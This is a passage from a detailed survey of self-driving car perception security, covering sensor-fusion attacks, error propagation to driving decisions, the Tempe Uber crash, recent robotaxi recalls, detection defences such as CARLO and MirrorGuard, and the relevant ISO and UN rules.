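| BEVFusion (camera and lidar) | 23% | 60% | 81% | 3% |
| DeepInteraction (camera and lidar) | 100% | 34% | 100% | 73% |
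| BEVFormer (cameras only) | 85% | Not tested | Not tested | 42% |

MSF-ADV originally succeeded more than 90% of the time but did far worse against BEVFusion. The version adapted for BEVFusion had to use a single shape for all positions of the cone, and the new method succeeded against the same network 81% of the time, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that newer networks are safer.

Cui and colleagues gave two feature-level networks, BEVFusion and DeepInteraction, altered data from one sensor and normal data from the other, and found that the networks had opposite weaknesses. Altered lidar data lowered BEVFusion's average score for the cone from 0.44 to 0.24, while altered images lowered it only to 0.37. By this measure, lidar accounts for about 74% of the combined effect, close to the 81% that Zhu and colleagues found. For DeepInteraction, altered images lowered the score from 0.54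 to 0.05, and altered lidar data lowered it to 0.37. Developers have to test each network because the type of fusion alone doesn't show which sensor is the weak one.

Earlier frames gave BEVFormer some protection when they showed the cone in its normal colours. The attack then succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 86% when the altered cone appeared in those frames too. The result also depends on how researchers simulate the older data. Against BEVFusion, the attack succeeded 82% of the time when they generated each lidar sweep from the car's position at that moment, but 59% when they copied the newest points into the older sweeps.

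The attack on BEVFormer also depended on the viewing position. With a cone optimized for several angles, the average score was 0.07 near the distance the team had designed it for, but 0.60 at 10 m. All these tests were white-box and digital, and nobody has yet built one of the cones and tested it on real sensors.

### What an attacker has to know

Most attacks on fused detection are white-box, meaning that the attacker needs detailed knowledge of the network. Zhu and colleagues consider this realistic because some driving software is open source and an attacker could buy the same model of car and study it. Getting this knowledge is harder with a robotaxi whose operator doesn't sell its vehicles or publish its networks. The frustum attack doesn't require it, but the attacker needs detailed knowledge of the lidar and enough control over its signals to add points at a chosen distance, which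 newer lidars make difficult.

Some of the tests by Wang and colleagues make small, freely chosen changes to every pixel, which are also hard to produce on a road. *Unity is Strength?* (2024) instead models what known physical attacks do to sensor data. Its benchmark compares seven fused detectors and five single-sensor ones under five lidar attacks and six camera attacks.

In *The Next Frontier in AV Security*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 peer-reviewed studies of attacks on self-driving cars' perception. They found that only a few examined fusion and that there was little testing in real conditions. To illustrate the gap, they simulated an attack that combined infrared laser light with false lidar points, and it produced phantoms with high confidence scores. Most of the studies above tried to hide real objects, so much less is known about phantoms that appear in several sensors'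 data at once. The simulation suggests that such phantoms are possible, but it did not test whether an attacker could keep both signals aligned on a moving car.

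## From wrong detections to wrong driving

A wrong detection that gets past sensor fusion must still pass through tracking, prediction and planning before it changes how the car drives. Any of these stages can remove the error or make it worse.

### What tracking filters out

A tracker usually waits for detections in several frames before it accepts that an object exists. Suppose it runs ten times a second and confirms an object after detections in three consecutive frames. If random noise causes a false detection at a particular spot in 1% of frames, the chance of one appearing there in three given frames is one in a million. But if spray causes a false detection there in every frame, the tracker confirms it as an object within 0.3 seconds.

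Tracking also helps when the detector briefly misses a real car. The tracker estimates the car's position from its last known speed, so a gap of a few frames does little harm. If the detector misses a tracked car in half of all frames, at random, the chance that it misses the next five is only 3%. If it misses the car in 90% of frames, the chance is 59%, and the car will probably soon disappear from the output.

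The same rules can keep the tracker from confirming a car in the first place. If the detector misses the car in 90% of frames, the chance of three detections in a row during the next two seconds is about 2%. The detector finds the car twice on average in that time, but the tracker treats those detections as noise.

A high miss rate need not mean a crash, because the timing of the misses matters. Suppose a self-driving car approaches a stopped car at 60 km/h, and its detector misses the stopped car in 82 of 100 frames. If the 18 correct detections come last, they begin when the stopped car is 30 m away. The tracker needs about 5 m to confirm it, which leaves 25 m. Braking at 7 m/s² takes 20 m, so the self-driving car can stop in time. If the 18 correct detections come first, the tracker deletes the stopped car long before the self-driving car reaches it.

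### How prediction enlarges an error

Prediction can turn a small position error into a large one. If a box drifts sideways by 10 cm per frame at 10 frames per second, the tracker measures a sideways speed of 1 m/s, and the predicted position three seconds ahead is 3 m off, almost the width of a lane. The planner may then brake because of a predicted cut-in by a car that is staying in its lane.

An error in the car's estimate of its own position can have a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues shifted that estimate by less than a metre in a nuScenes scene, and the prediction software wrongly forecast that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car.

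Full driving systems have some safeguards that simplified research software lacks. Apollo, for example, smooths each object's path before predicting its motion and may skip prediction for objects that move too slowly. A drifting box around a parked car might therefore have no effect in Apollo.

Unnecessary braking can cause a crash. In May 2026 Hyundai recalled more than 421,000 vehicles because their front-camera software could apply the brakes too early, according to Fox Business' *Hyundai recalls over 421,000 vehicles to fix software bug causing unexpected braking* (2026). Of the 376 reports Hyundai received, four described crashes in which a closely following vehicle rear-ended the Hyundai. These cars have driver assistance, but the same could happen to a robotaxi.

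### Mapping how errors spread

Zhang and colleagues trace such sequences with a diagram they call a System Error Propagation Graph. Each node is an attack, an error in one part of the driving system, or a physical consequence such as a collision. Arrows show which nodes can cause which others and under what conditions, such as lidar dominating sensor fusion.

Each node also has ratings for properties such as how precisely an attacker controls the error, how close the error is to the car and how continuous the error is. Continuity is low for an error in a single frame, medium for one that recurs unreliably and high for one in every frame. An attack that works in fewer than 90% of frames rates no higher than medium, but tracking can raise the resulting error's continuity to high by filling the gaps. Corrupting a track requires medium continuity, and corrupting a prediction requires high continuity.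 To cause hard braking or a collision, the error must also affect the space close to the moving car.

In the phantom-vehicle example, false lidar points can cause hard braking in two ways. The simpler way is to create a phantom directly in front of the car, so that the planner brakes at once. This is difficult within about 5 m, because a real vehicle that close returns a dense, detailed set of points. The other way is to create a moving phantom farther away. The tracker confirms it, the prediction software predicts that it will enter the car's path, and the planner brakes hard even though no false points have appeared near the car.

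Zhang and colleagues consider the moving phantom more feasible with existing spoofing techniques. It avoids the close-range problem, but the attacker has to control the false points well enough from frame to frame to imitate plausible movement. Newer lidars make this difficult. The false obstacle in the 2025 road tests was a wall, which doesn't need to move like a vehicle.

The graph gives no probabilities, so it can show a possible route to a crash but not how likely it is. Its ratings depend on expert judgement. Of 15 security researchers who reviewed graphs of papers they knew well, nearly all approved of how the graphs represented the attacks, but only 53% approved of how the graphs handled uncertainty. The method is most useful for finding conditions that a study has left out. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or localization in the survey, researchers had tested only four against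 sensor fusion.

Zhang and colleagues also showed that a wrong label can disrupt prediction even when the detector finds the object. In a nuScenes scene, they switched a nearby vehicle's label between "car" and "motorcycle". The tracker treated the motorcycle as a new object, and after half a second it deleted the original car along with its past movement. The new track was too short for the prediction software to use, so the system had no forecast for the vehicle. The demonstration used selected data and did not measure a failure rate, but a similar error had already contributed to a death, and Apollo and Autoware also use object types in tracking.

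### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and its software reported no sensor failures. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the software interpreted her.

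| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle (lidar) | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object (lidar) | Alternating between stationary and along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Stationary |
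| 2.5 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object (lidar) | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | In the car's lane |

When radar first detected her, the car was about 110 m away and travelling at 44 mph. Even with the software's limits on how hard and how quickly it could brake, the car needed about 41 m to stop, so radar and lidar had both detected her early enough for it to stop.

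The software predicted an object's path from its label and past positions. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. Each time the label changed, the software did not use any of the earlier positions in its next prediction. Lidar had been detecting the woman for 2.6 seconds when her label changed to "bicycle", 2.6 seconds before impact. In that time, a person walking at 1.4 m/s could cross a whole lane. Her earlier positions would have shown her moving towards the car's path, but after the label change the software treated her as stationary.

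When detection changed from radar to lidar, the software also discarded radar's estimate of her speed. It treated the first lidar detection as a new object whose speed it couldn't determine. Radar's speed measurement would have revealed little about her sideways movement, though, so her successive positions would have been more useful.

The software never labelled her a pedestrian. Even if it had, it was not designed to assume that pedestrians away from a crosswalk intended to cross the road. It might have predicted from her speed that she would cross, but only while it kept detecting her as a pedestrian.

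The software recognized an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber was worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres, so it had programmed the car to delay braking for one second in emergencies while the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. When the second ended, the car could no longer avoid a collision within the software's braking limits. Uber had not designed the system to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit the pedestrian.

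The delay and the braking limits probably made the impact much harder. The car was about 22 m away 1.2 seconds before impact, and police calculated that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road. If it had braked fully from that point, allowing 0.3 seconds for the brakes to respond, the impact speed would have fallen to about 19 mph.

Volvo, which made the car, had fitted its own emergency braking system, but it was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. One reason was that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overstates how well the system would have performed. Still, it suggests that a simpler system that was allowed to brake might have done better than Uber's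 system, which had more sensors.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changed, allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and brake without the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognized the woman 88 m away and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact, but the engineers already knew this crash in detail. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before the crash.

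The NTSB said the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. It also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid hitting the woman or reduce the impact.

### Recalls that involve perception or prediction

Some of the recall reports that companies file with the US regulator NHTSA describe collisions in which a self-driving car misjudged an object. In May 2024 an empty Waymo hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in an alley in Phoenix. It was travelling at 8 mph, according to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which covered 672 vehicles, lists four conditions that all had to hold for such a crash: the perception system gave the pole a low "damage score",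 the map had no hard road edge beside the pole, the pole was in the car's intended path, and there was nothing else nearby that the car would avoid.

Waymo doesn't define the damage score, but it presumably estimates how much harm hitting the object would do. If so, the car detected the pole but underestimated the harm of hitting it. Waymo changed the software and the map. *the waymo utility pole crash* (2024), a commentary on the recall, notes that Waymo hasn't explained why reviews, simulation and road testing didn't catch the low score.

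Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles in May 2025 over collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. NHTSA had asked about seven such collisions, and Waymo reported nine more. None caused an injury. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions to how the software detected the object "or how the Waymo ADS responded to the detection", so it does not establish whether perception or planning failed.

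Chains are difficult for lidar to detect. The example lidar from earlier sections has rows of beams 14 cm apart at 20 m, so a taut, level chain 2 cm thick would fall between two rows about six times in seven, ignoring the width of the beams. A gate returns many more points, so sparse data is less likely to explain the collisions with gates.

A rarer prediction failure occurred in Phoenix in December 2023. A tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo hit the pickup, and several minutes later another Waymo hit it too. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) says that the software may have wrongly predicted the towed vehicle's motion. As in Tempe, the software had an object in view but mispredicted how it would move. The second collision shows how an unusual scene can make every car with the same software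 fail, however many sensors each has.

In July 2026, Zoox issued a recall to update its robotaxis' software because smoke could confuse them (Campbell, 2026, *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke*). The report concerns a hazard, not a collision, but smoke can obscure both camera images and lidar data, so it could make both sensors fail together.

### Errors in planning

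Other recalls concern cars that apparently detected a hazard but responded wrongly. In April 2026 an empty Waymo entered a flooded road. According to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026), the recalled software could detect standing water on faster roads and slow down but fail to stop. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers cars that stopped for school buses and then set off while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was out. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) covers cars that crossed lane lines unnecessarily near intersections. Better lidar or radar detection would probably not have prevented any of these errors.

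Crashes involving cars from Avride, a robotaxi company that works with Uber, are harder to classify. NHTSA opened an investigation in May into Avride cars that changed lanes into other vehicles and failed to avoid objects in the road (*ODI Resume*, 2026). *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* (Jones, 2026) reports 16 crashes, including collisions with a dumpster and the door of a parked truck. All the cars had a human supervisor, and one crash caused a minor injury.

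Avride recalled its software in August. Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) cites 21 incidents and gives the cause as "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence". That wording suggests a planning error. So does The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, which describes software that could change lanes or merge without yielding. But a planner could also steer into a dumpster with high confidence if perception had missed it or misjudged its width.

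Waymo issued a recall because its cars could enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. It is similarly unclear here whether the cars failed to detect the cones or barriers, or detected them but didn't recognize that the lane was closed. Waymo said it knew of no collisions from this problem.

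### What public records leave out

Waymo's reports on the pole, the gates and the pickup don't mention lidar, radar or cameras, and all three list the cause of the defect only as "NR", for "not reported". To find out where an error began, an outside investigator would need each sensor's detections with their times, labels and confidence scores, along with the fused result and the planner's decision. The NTSB had much of this for the Tempe crash because Uber supplied the car's recorded data.

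Without such records, several explanations fit the gate collisions equally well. The lidar might have returned too few points, the detector might not have learned to recognize gates, or fusion might have discarded a correct detection. Each fault would need a different fix, such as a higher-resolution lidar, more training data or a different fusion rule, but the public can't tell which one Waymo needed.

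Recalls also leave out failures masked by other sensors, because there is no collision to report when the car stops correctly. The public record therefore can't show how often fusion corrected an error, or how often a car was relying on its last working sensor.

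## Consistency checks, monitoring and safety rules

Sensor data can show signs of being wrong even when the detector reports high confidence. A phantom car may let laser beams pass through it, appear suddenly, be missing from the camera image, or come from a signal that the self-driving car's radar didn't send. Researchers have built checks for each of these signs, and most work well against the attacks they were designed to detect.

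### Beams that pass through a car

Sun and colleagues developed CARLO, which checks each box the detector draws, using the fact that lidar beams pass through a sparse phantom. A quick test first calculates what share of the lidar points in the directions the box covers lie behind it. A high share suggests a phantom. Points from the road surface make the result less clear, so CARLO sends uncertain boxes to a slower test, which divides the box into 25 cm cells and calculates what share of them the beams crossed without hitting anything. The slow test takes about 100 ms per vehicle, but it runs so rarely that CARLO averages 8.5 ms.

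On KITTI, CARLO caught about 95% of injected phantoms, cutting their average success rate to 5.5%. At least 99.5% of the boxes it rejected were phantoms. The other rejected boxes were real vehicles at least 40 m away, which Sun and colleagues consider too far to affect immediate driving. That is reasonable in a city, but a car travelling at 100 km/h needs about 55 m to stop, even when braking hard at 7 m/s².

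The same team's alternative, sequential view fusion (SVF), changes the detector instead of checking its output. An extra network takes the scene as seen from the lidar's position and estimates the probability that each point belongs to a vehicle. The detector then receives these probabilities along with the points. SVF cut the attack's average success rate to 2.3%, but it requires retraining and lowered average precision on moderately difficult cars by two to three points.

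Sun and colleagues also simulated attackers who knew about the defences. Against CARLO, the attacker tried to make the detector draw a smaller box with less empty space in it. Against SVF, the attacker tried to raise the probabilities, but their average stayed below 0.2, compared with 0.73 for real vehicles. Both attacks failed, but these attackers could only move the false points as a group and could inject no more than 200.

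The frustum attack of Hallyburton and colleagues, which places false points in line with a real car, defeated both CARLO and SVF without using any knowledge of either defence. Of the attacks that succeeded without a defence, 92% to 100% still worked against CARLO, depending on the detector. Against SVF, 90% still worked, because the false points overlap the real car when viewed from the lidar.

### Shadows, gaps and mirrors

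Other checks use the shadow that a real object leaves in the point cloud. *Shadow-Catcher* (2020) calculates where each detected object's shadow should fall and tests whether the points there are consistent with a real shadow. If they aren't, a classifier decides whether the object is a phantom or a real object with false points added behind it.

Hallyburton and colleagues tested this method on four camera-lidar networks. It missed 58% to 91% of frustum attacks and wrongly rejected 64% to 97% of real objects. They had to rebuild the method without the original code, which may explain some of the errors. But they found that the original evaluation had tuned the method's settings on the test data and used the objects' true bounding boxes, which a moving car doesn't have.

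Shadows can also reveal hidden objects. *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Hau and Demetriou, 2022) presents a method that searches for shadows and then for the obstacles that cause them. The method works if the detector has missed an object whose points are still in the data. When Cao and colleagues used false pulses to remove all of an object's points, it detected none of the 80 attacks, because it relies on finding points in front of the shadow.

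CARLO couldn't detect these removals either, since it only examines boxes that the detector has drawn. It even made partial removal slightly more effective, because a pedestrian with few remaining points looks like a sparse phantom, so CARLO discards the correct detection. To hide a pedestrian, the attack had to clear a sector averaging 3.3 degrees without CARLO, but only 2.7 degrees with it.

Cao and colleagues proposed two checks. One compares the shadows in the scan with those that the detected objects should cast. It caught 91.2% of attacks but raised false alarms in 17.5% of normal scenes. The other looks for an empty sector more than one degree wide. It detected all 3,000 simulated attacks and all 611 recorded ones, with false alarms in 0.02% of 7,480 normal KITTI scenes, and took 7.9 ms per scene. This second check works only if the attack leaves a gap, and the later removal method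 of Sato and colleagues would probably fill that gap because it replaces true points with randomly scattered false ones.

Mirrors, like adversarial objects, produce genuine echoes, so the protections inside newer lidars don't help. *MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) uses the geometry of reflection to find the false points. Its software looks for large flat surfaces with points behind them. If the surface is opaque, no direct echo can have come from behind it, so those points must be reflections. They should also be dim, because the light strikes the mirror twice. A mirror that reflects 80% of the light returns only 64% of the signal (0.8²). The software confirms a phantom object over several scans and then deletes its points.

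In nine recordings of a real mirror attack, MirrorGuard removed 96.3% of the phantom vehicle's points and kept 99.99% of all other points, taking 59 ms per scan. In simulated drives without MirrorGuard, a car running Autoware stopped for the phantom every time and was rear-ended whenever another car was following. With MirrorGuard, neither happened in any simulation of the original attack. The method covers only flat mirrors that are large enough to recognize and that keep the phantom in view for several scans. It does not address hidden objects or bad weather.

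### Objects without a past

A real car rarely appears in the middle of an empty road from one frame to the next. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) uses this fact to detect spoofed cars with a check called 3D-TC2. A motion network uses the previous 20 frames to predict what should occupy each cell of the ground now. If it predicts something other than a car for most of the cells inside a detected car's box, the software flags the car. 3D-TC2 caught more than 98% of the spoofed cars and could process 41 frames per second.

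*ADoPT* (2023) compares points instead of boxes. It estimates how the points in earlier frames have moved, shifts them to their expected positions and overlays the new frame. It treats a cluster made up entirely of new points as suspicious. The paper also retested CARLO and 3D-TC2 on nuScenes. The table gives the share of normal frames that caused a false alarm and the share of false objects detected. The sparse phantoms were fake cars with few points, like those in the original CARLO tests.

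| Check | False alarms, dense test | Dense cars detected | Dense pedestrians detected | False alarms, sparse test | Sparse cars detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLO | 47.2% | 48.0% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 54.4% |
| 3D-TC2 with PointPillars | 20.7% | 98.6% | 56.9% | 16.6% | 53.5% |
| 3D-TC2 with SECOND | 19.6% | 98.3% | 47.5% | 16.3% | 84.2% |
| ADoPT | 4.5% | 97.2% | 95.2% | 9.3% | 85.4% |

CARLO did little better than chance here. Its designers set its thresholds on KITTI, whose lidar has twice as many beams, so the change of sensor may partly explain the result. A check, like a detector, can evidently suffer from domain shift.

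ADoPT had the fewest false alarms but took 2.1 seconds to produce a result. A car at 60 km/h travels 35 m in that time. A faster version took 0.7 seconds and kept about 87% of the original accuracy.

These tests of 3D-TC2 and ADoPT injected each phantom into a single frame. If an attacker keeps it there, the phantom soon appears in the past frames that the checks rely on. *ADoPT* suggests deleting false points as soon as the software detects them, so that they never enter this history, but with a two-second delay, about 20 more frames would arrive before the deletion. You et al. assume an attacker who knows their defence completely, but they don't test one who adapts to it.

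Hallyburton and colleagues tested sustained attacks against a standard tracker. The tracker checked whether each new detection's distance from the predicted position was within the range expected for 99% of genuine measurements. The researchers moved a false car gradually towards the self-driving car for two seconds. The tracker accepted eight of the ten false detections and predicted a collision in just over a second. In another test, they shifted the track of a real car ahead over one second, so that it seemed to be pulling away. Adaptive cruise control would then speed up.

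### Sensors that disagree

Comparing sensors can expose a phantom object that has a plausible shape and is consistent over time. LIFE, for example, compares lidar points with stereo camera images, and should detect false points on a visibly empty road. Hallyburton and colleagues didn't run LIFE, but they argue that it would miss the frustum attack because the image does show a car in that direction. They cite a similar limitation reported by LIFE's developers.

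A check that compares distances as well as directions would be harder to fool. If radar measured the real car correctly and the phantom was 7 m behind it, the measurement errors assumed earlier would give a disagreement score of about 14, far above the usual limit of 3. A thermal camera could expose a mirror phantom because the phantom has no heat signature, but Bouferroum and colleagues note that hot surroundings, rain and a dirty lens make this method less reliable.

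Few measured results exist for consistency checks between sensors. None of the evaluations above provides a detection rate, a false-alarm rate and a delay for a check that compares lidar, radar and camera. Khan and colleagues list the absence of defences based on consistency between sensors as a research gap, which is a slight overstatement because LIFE is one such defence.

A car also needs a rule for how to respond when it detects that its sensors disagree. Suppose only the lidar reports a stopped car ahead, and hitting a real car would do 50 times as much harm as braking hard for a car that isn't there. If braking hard would prevent the collision, it reduces the expected harm whenever the chance that the car is real exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. A majority vote among the sensors would ignore the report. Slowing gently does less harm than braking hard if the report is false, and it gives the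 sensors time to collect more evidence.

The pattern of disagreements can help identify the cause. If the lidar misses one car that the camera and radar both detect, the problem may be that car's dark paint or a local attack. If it misses ten of twelve such cars, the lidar itself has probably failed, and the software should rely on it less everywhere.

### Authenticating radar echoes

A radar can test whether an echo is its own by changing its signal unpredictably. Sun, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is in Control?*, call this challenge and response. In one version, the radar gives each chirp n a random starting phase φₙ. A real echo carries the same phase, so the phase cancels when the radar mixes the echo with the outgoing signal (φₙ − φₙ = 0). A false signal with a fixed phase doesn't cancel φₙ, so the phase of the mixed signal changes randomly from chirp to chirp.

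To measure speed, the radar adds up the signals from N chirps. Real echoes add in phase and reach N times the amplitude of a single echo, while signals with random phases reach only about √N times. With 128 chirps, the challenge would therefore cut the false echo's peak to about 1/128 of its power. In the experiment, the false echo became a smear without a distinct peak. In principle, the method needs only one burst of chirps, so it adds little delay. The team gave no detection or false-alarm rates, and the attacker in the test did not try to copy the changing phase.

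An attacker who alters the radar's own reflections, as in mmSpoof, doesn't need to copy the signal's random phase, because the reflections already carry it. So do the echoes from the physical objects used in the TileMask attack.

The team's other method relies on small hardware differences that make each transmitter's signal slightly different. Software measures statistical features of the received signal, such as the spread and asymmetry of its strength and phase. It learns what is normal from 3,000 signals recorded without an attack, then flags anything unusual. The reported accuracy is 98.9%, but the test set, as described, contains only signals recorded under attack, so this figure doesn't measure false alarms. False alarms could be a serious problem because the received signal combines echoes from everything in view, so an unfamiliar street might also look unusual.

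### Why rare attacks make false alarms costly

A low false-alarm rate per frame can still produce many alarms. At 10 frames per second, the empty-sector check's 0.02% rate would mean a false alarm about every eight minutes, and ADoPT's 4.5% rate would mean one about every two seconds.

Suppose 1,000 cars each drive for ten hours a day, and one of them experiences a one-second attack. At ten frames a second, the fleet processes 360 million frames. With a false-alarm rate of 0.02%, it raises 72,000 false alarms and at most ten correct ones, so at most about one alarm in 7,200 is genuine. CARLO's 99.5% precision on KITTI is consistent with this, because every attacked frame in those tests contained a phantom, while almost no frames in real traffic would.

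As in tracking, requiring an alarm in three consecutive frames would remove random errors but not persistent ones, such as those caused by an unusual truck or tunnel entrance that triggers the check for as long as it is in view. Limiting each car to one false alarm per 1,000 hours would mean no more than one in 36 million frames. The KITTI test of the empty-sector check had only 7,480 frames, and even its 0.02% rate is uncertain because it is based on one or two false alarms.

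### Slowing, stopping or handing over

The harm a false alarm does depends on the fallback, which is what the car does when it stops trusting its sensors. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) simulated a car with emergency braking and adaptive cruise control. Phantom objects triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs, and in most of these cases the phantom lasted less than 0.3 seconds. When the car ahead disappeared from the data for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3% of runs ended in a collision. When that car reappeared, the software treated it as a new object and braked 0.6 seconds late on average.

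Ganiuly and colleagues inserted these errors directly into the list of detected objects, so the percentages measure how the controllers respond, not how often an attack would succeed. They recommend waiting for a detection to persist before emergency braking, avoiding abrupt changes in braking, and slowing down when detections become unstable. They report that these measures reduced collision risk and false emergency braking. However, waiting also delays braking when the detection is real, and a car at 30 m/s travels 9 m in 0.3 seconds.

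A fallback that stops the car suddenly in traffic can cause the crash it is meant to prevent. Suppose a self-driving car and a car 25 m behind it are both travelling at 25 m/s. If the self-driving car brakes at 6 m/s² and the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes equally hard, the second car hits the first at a relative speed of 9 m/s (32 km/h). If the self-driving car slows at 2 m/s² instead, and the driver behind still brakes at 6 m/s² after 1.5 seconds, the gap shrinks by less than 4 m.

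Handing over to a human driver is too slow when an obstacle is nearby, because a car at 60 km/h travels 167 m during a ten-second handover. A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so it has to continue with its remaining sensors, pull over or stop where it is. It can sometimes continue, as one Waymo did when it drove back to its depot with a branch caught in its wipers.

Attackers can also exploit the fallback. If suspicious-looking data is enough to stop the car, someone who wants to block a road doesn't need a convincing phantom. Sun and colleagues argue that if an attacker can inject about 1,500 points arranged like a real car, a lidar detector can't tell the difference and emergency braking is the safer response. However, an attacker who creates a phantom usually wants the car to brake.

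### What international rules require

None of the main international standards and UN regulations sets a specific test for lidar or radar spoofing, or for disagreement between sensors. They mostly require the manufacturer to identify such risks and show that it has dealt with them.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, such as a detector mistaking spray for a car. Manufacturers have to look for conditions that trigger such errors, reduce the risk and test the result, but the standard sets no minimum detection rate. It also excludes cybersecurity threats, so it covers a phantom object caused by fog but not one caused by an attacker's laser.

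ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it set safety requirements for an AI component, show that the training and test data suit those requirements, and monitor the component in use. They choose the numerical targets themselves. Both ISO documents are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

UN Regulation 155 is binding for new vehicles in countries that apply it, including the EU states and Japan. It requires manufacturers to assess cyber risks, protect the vehicle, test the protections and monitor for attacks. Its list of threats includes manipulating the data a sensor collects, but its example is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. A manufacturer could reasonably treat lidar spoofing as part of this threat, but the regulation doesn't specify which attacks to test or how many the car must withstand.

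UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, is more specific about perception. It requires the car to recognize conditions that shorten its detection range, and under it a single perception malfunction should not cause a hazardous event. If the driver must take over, the car normally has to wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself, and it should then brake no harder than 4 m/s² where possible. The track tests include a blocked lane and a car cutting in. Inspectors also check how the system reacts to simulated faults in individual components, which is the closest these rules come to testing bad sensor data. The regulation refers to Regulation 155 for cyberattacks.

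The UN has also drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems, including those without a driver. The draft relies mainly on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe, along with audits, tests and on-road monitoring. An assessor could ask for evidence about spoofing or conflicting sensor readings, but the manufacturer would choose most of the tests.
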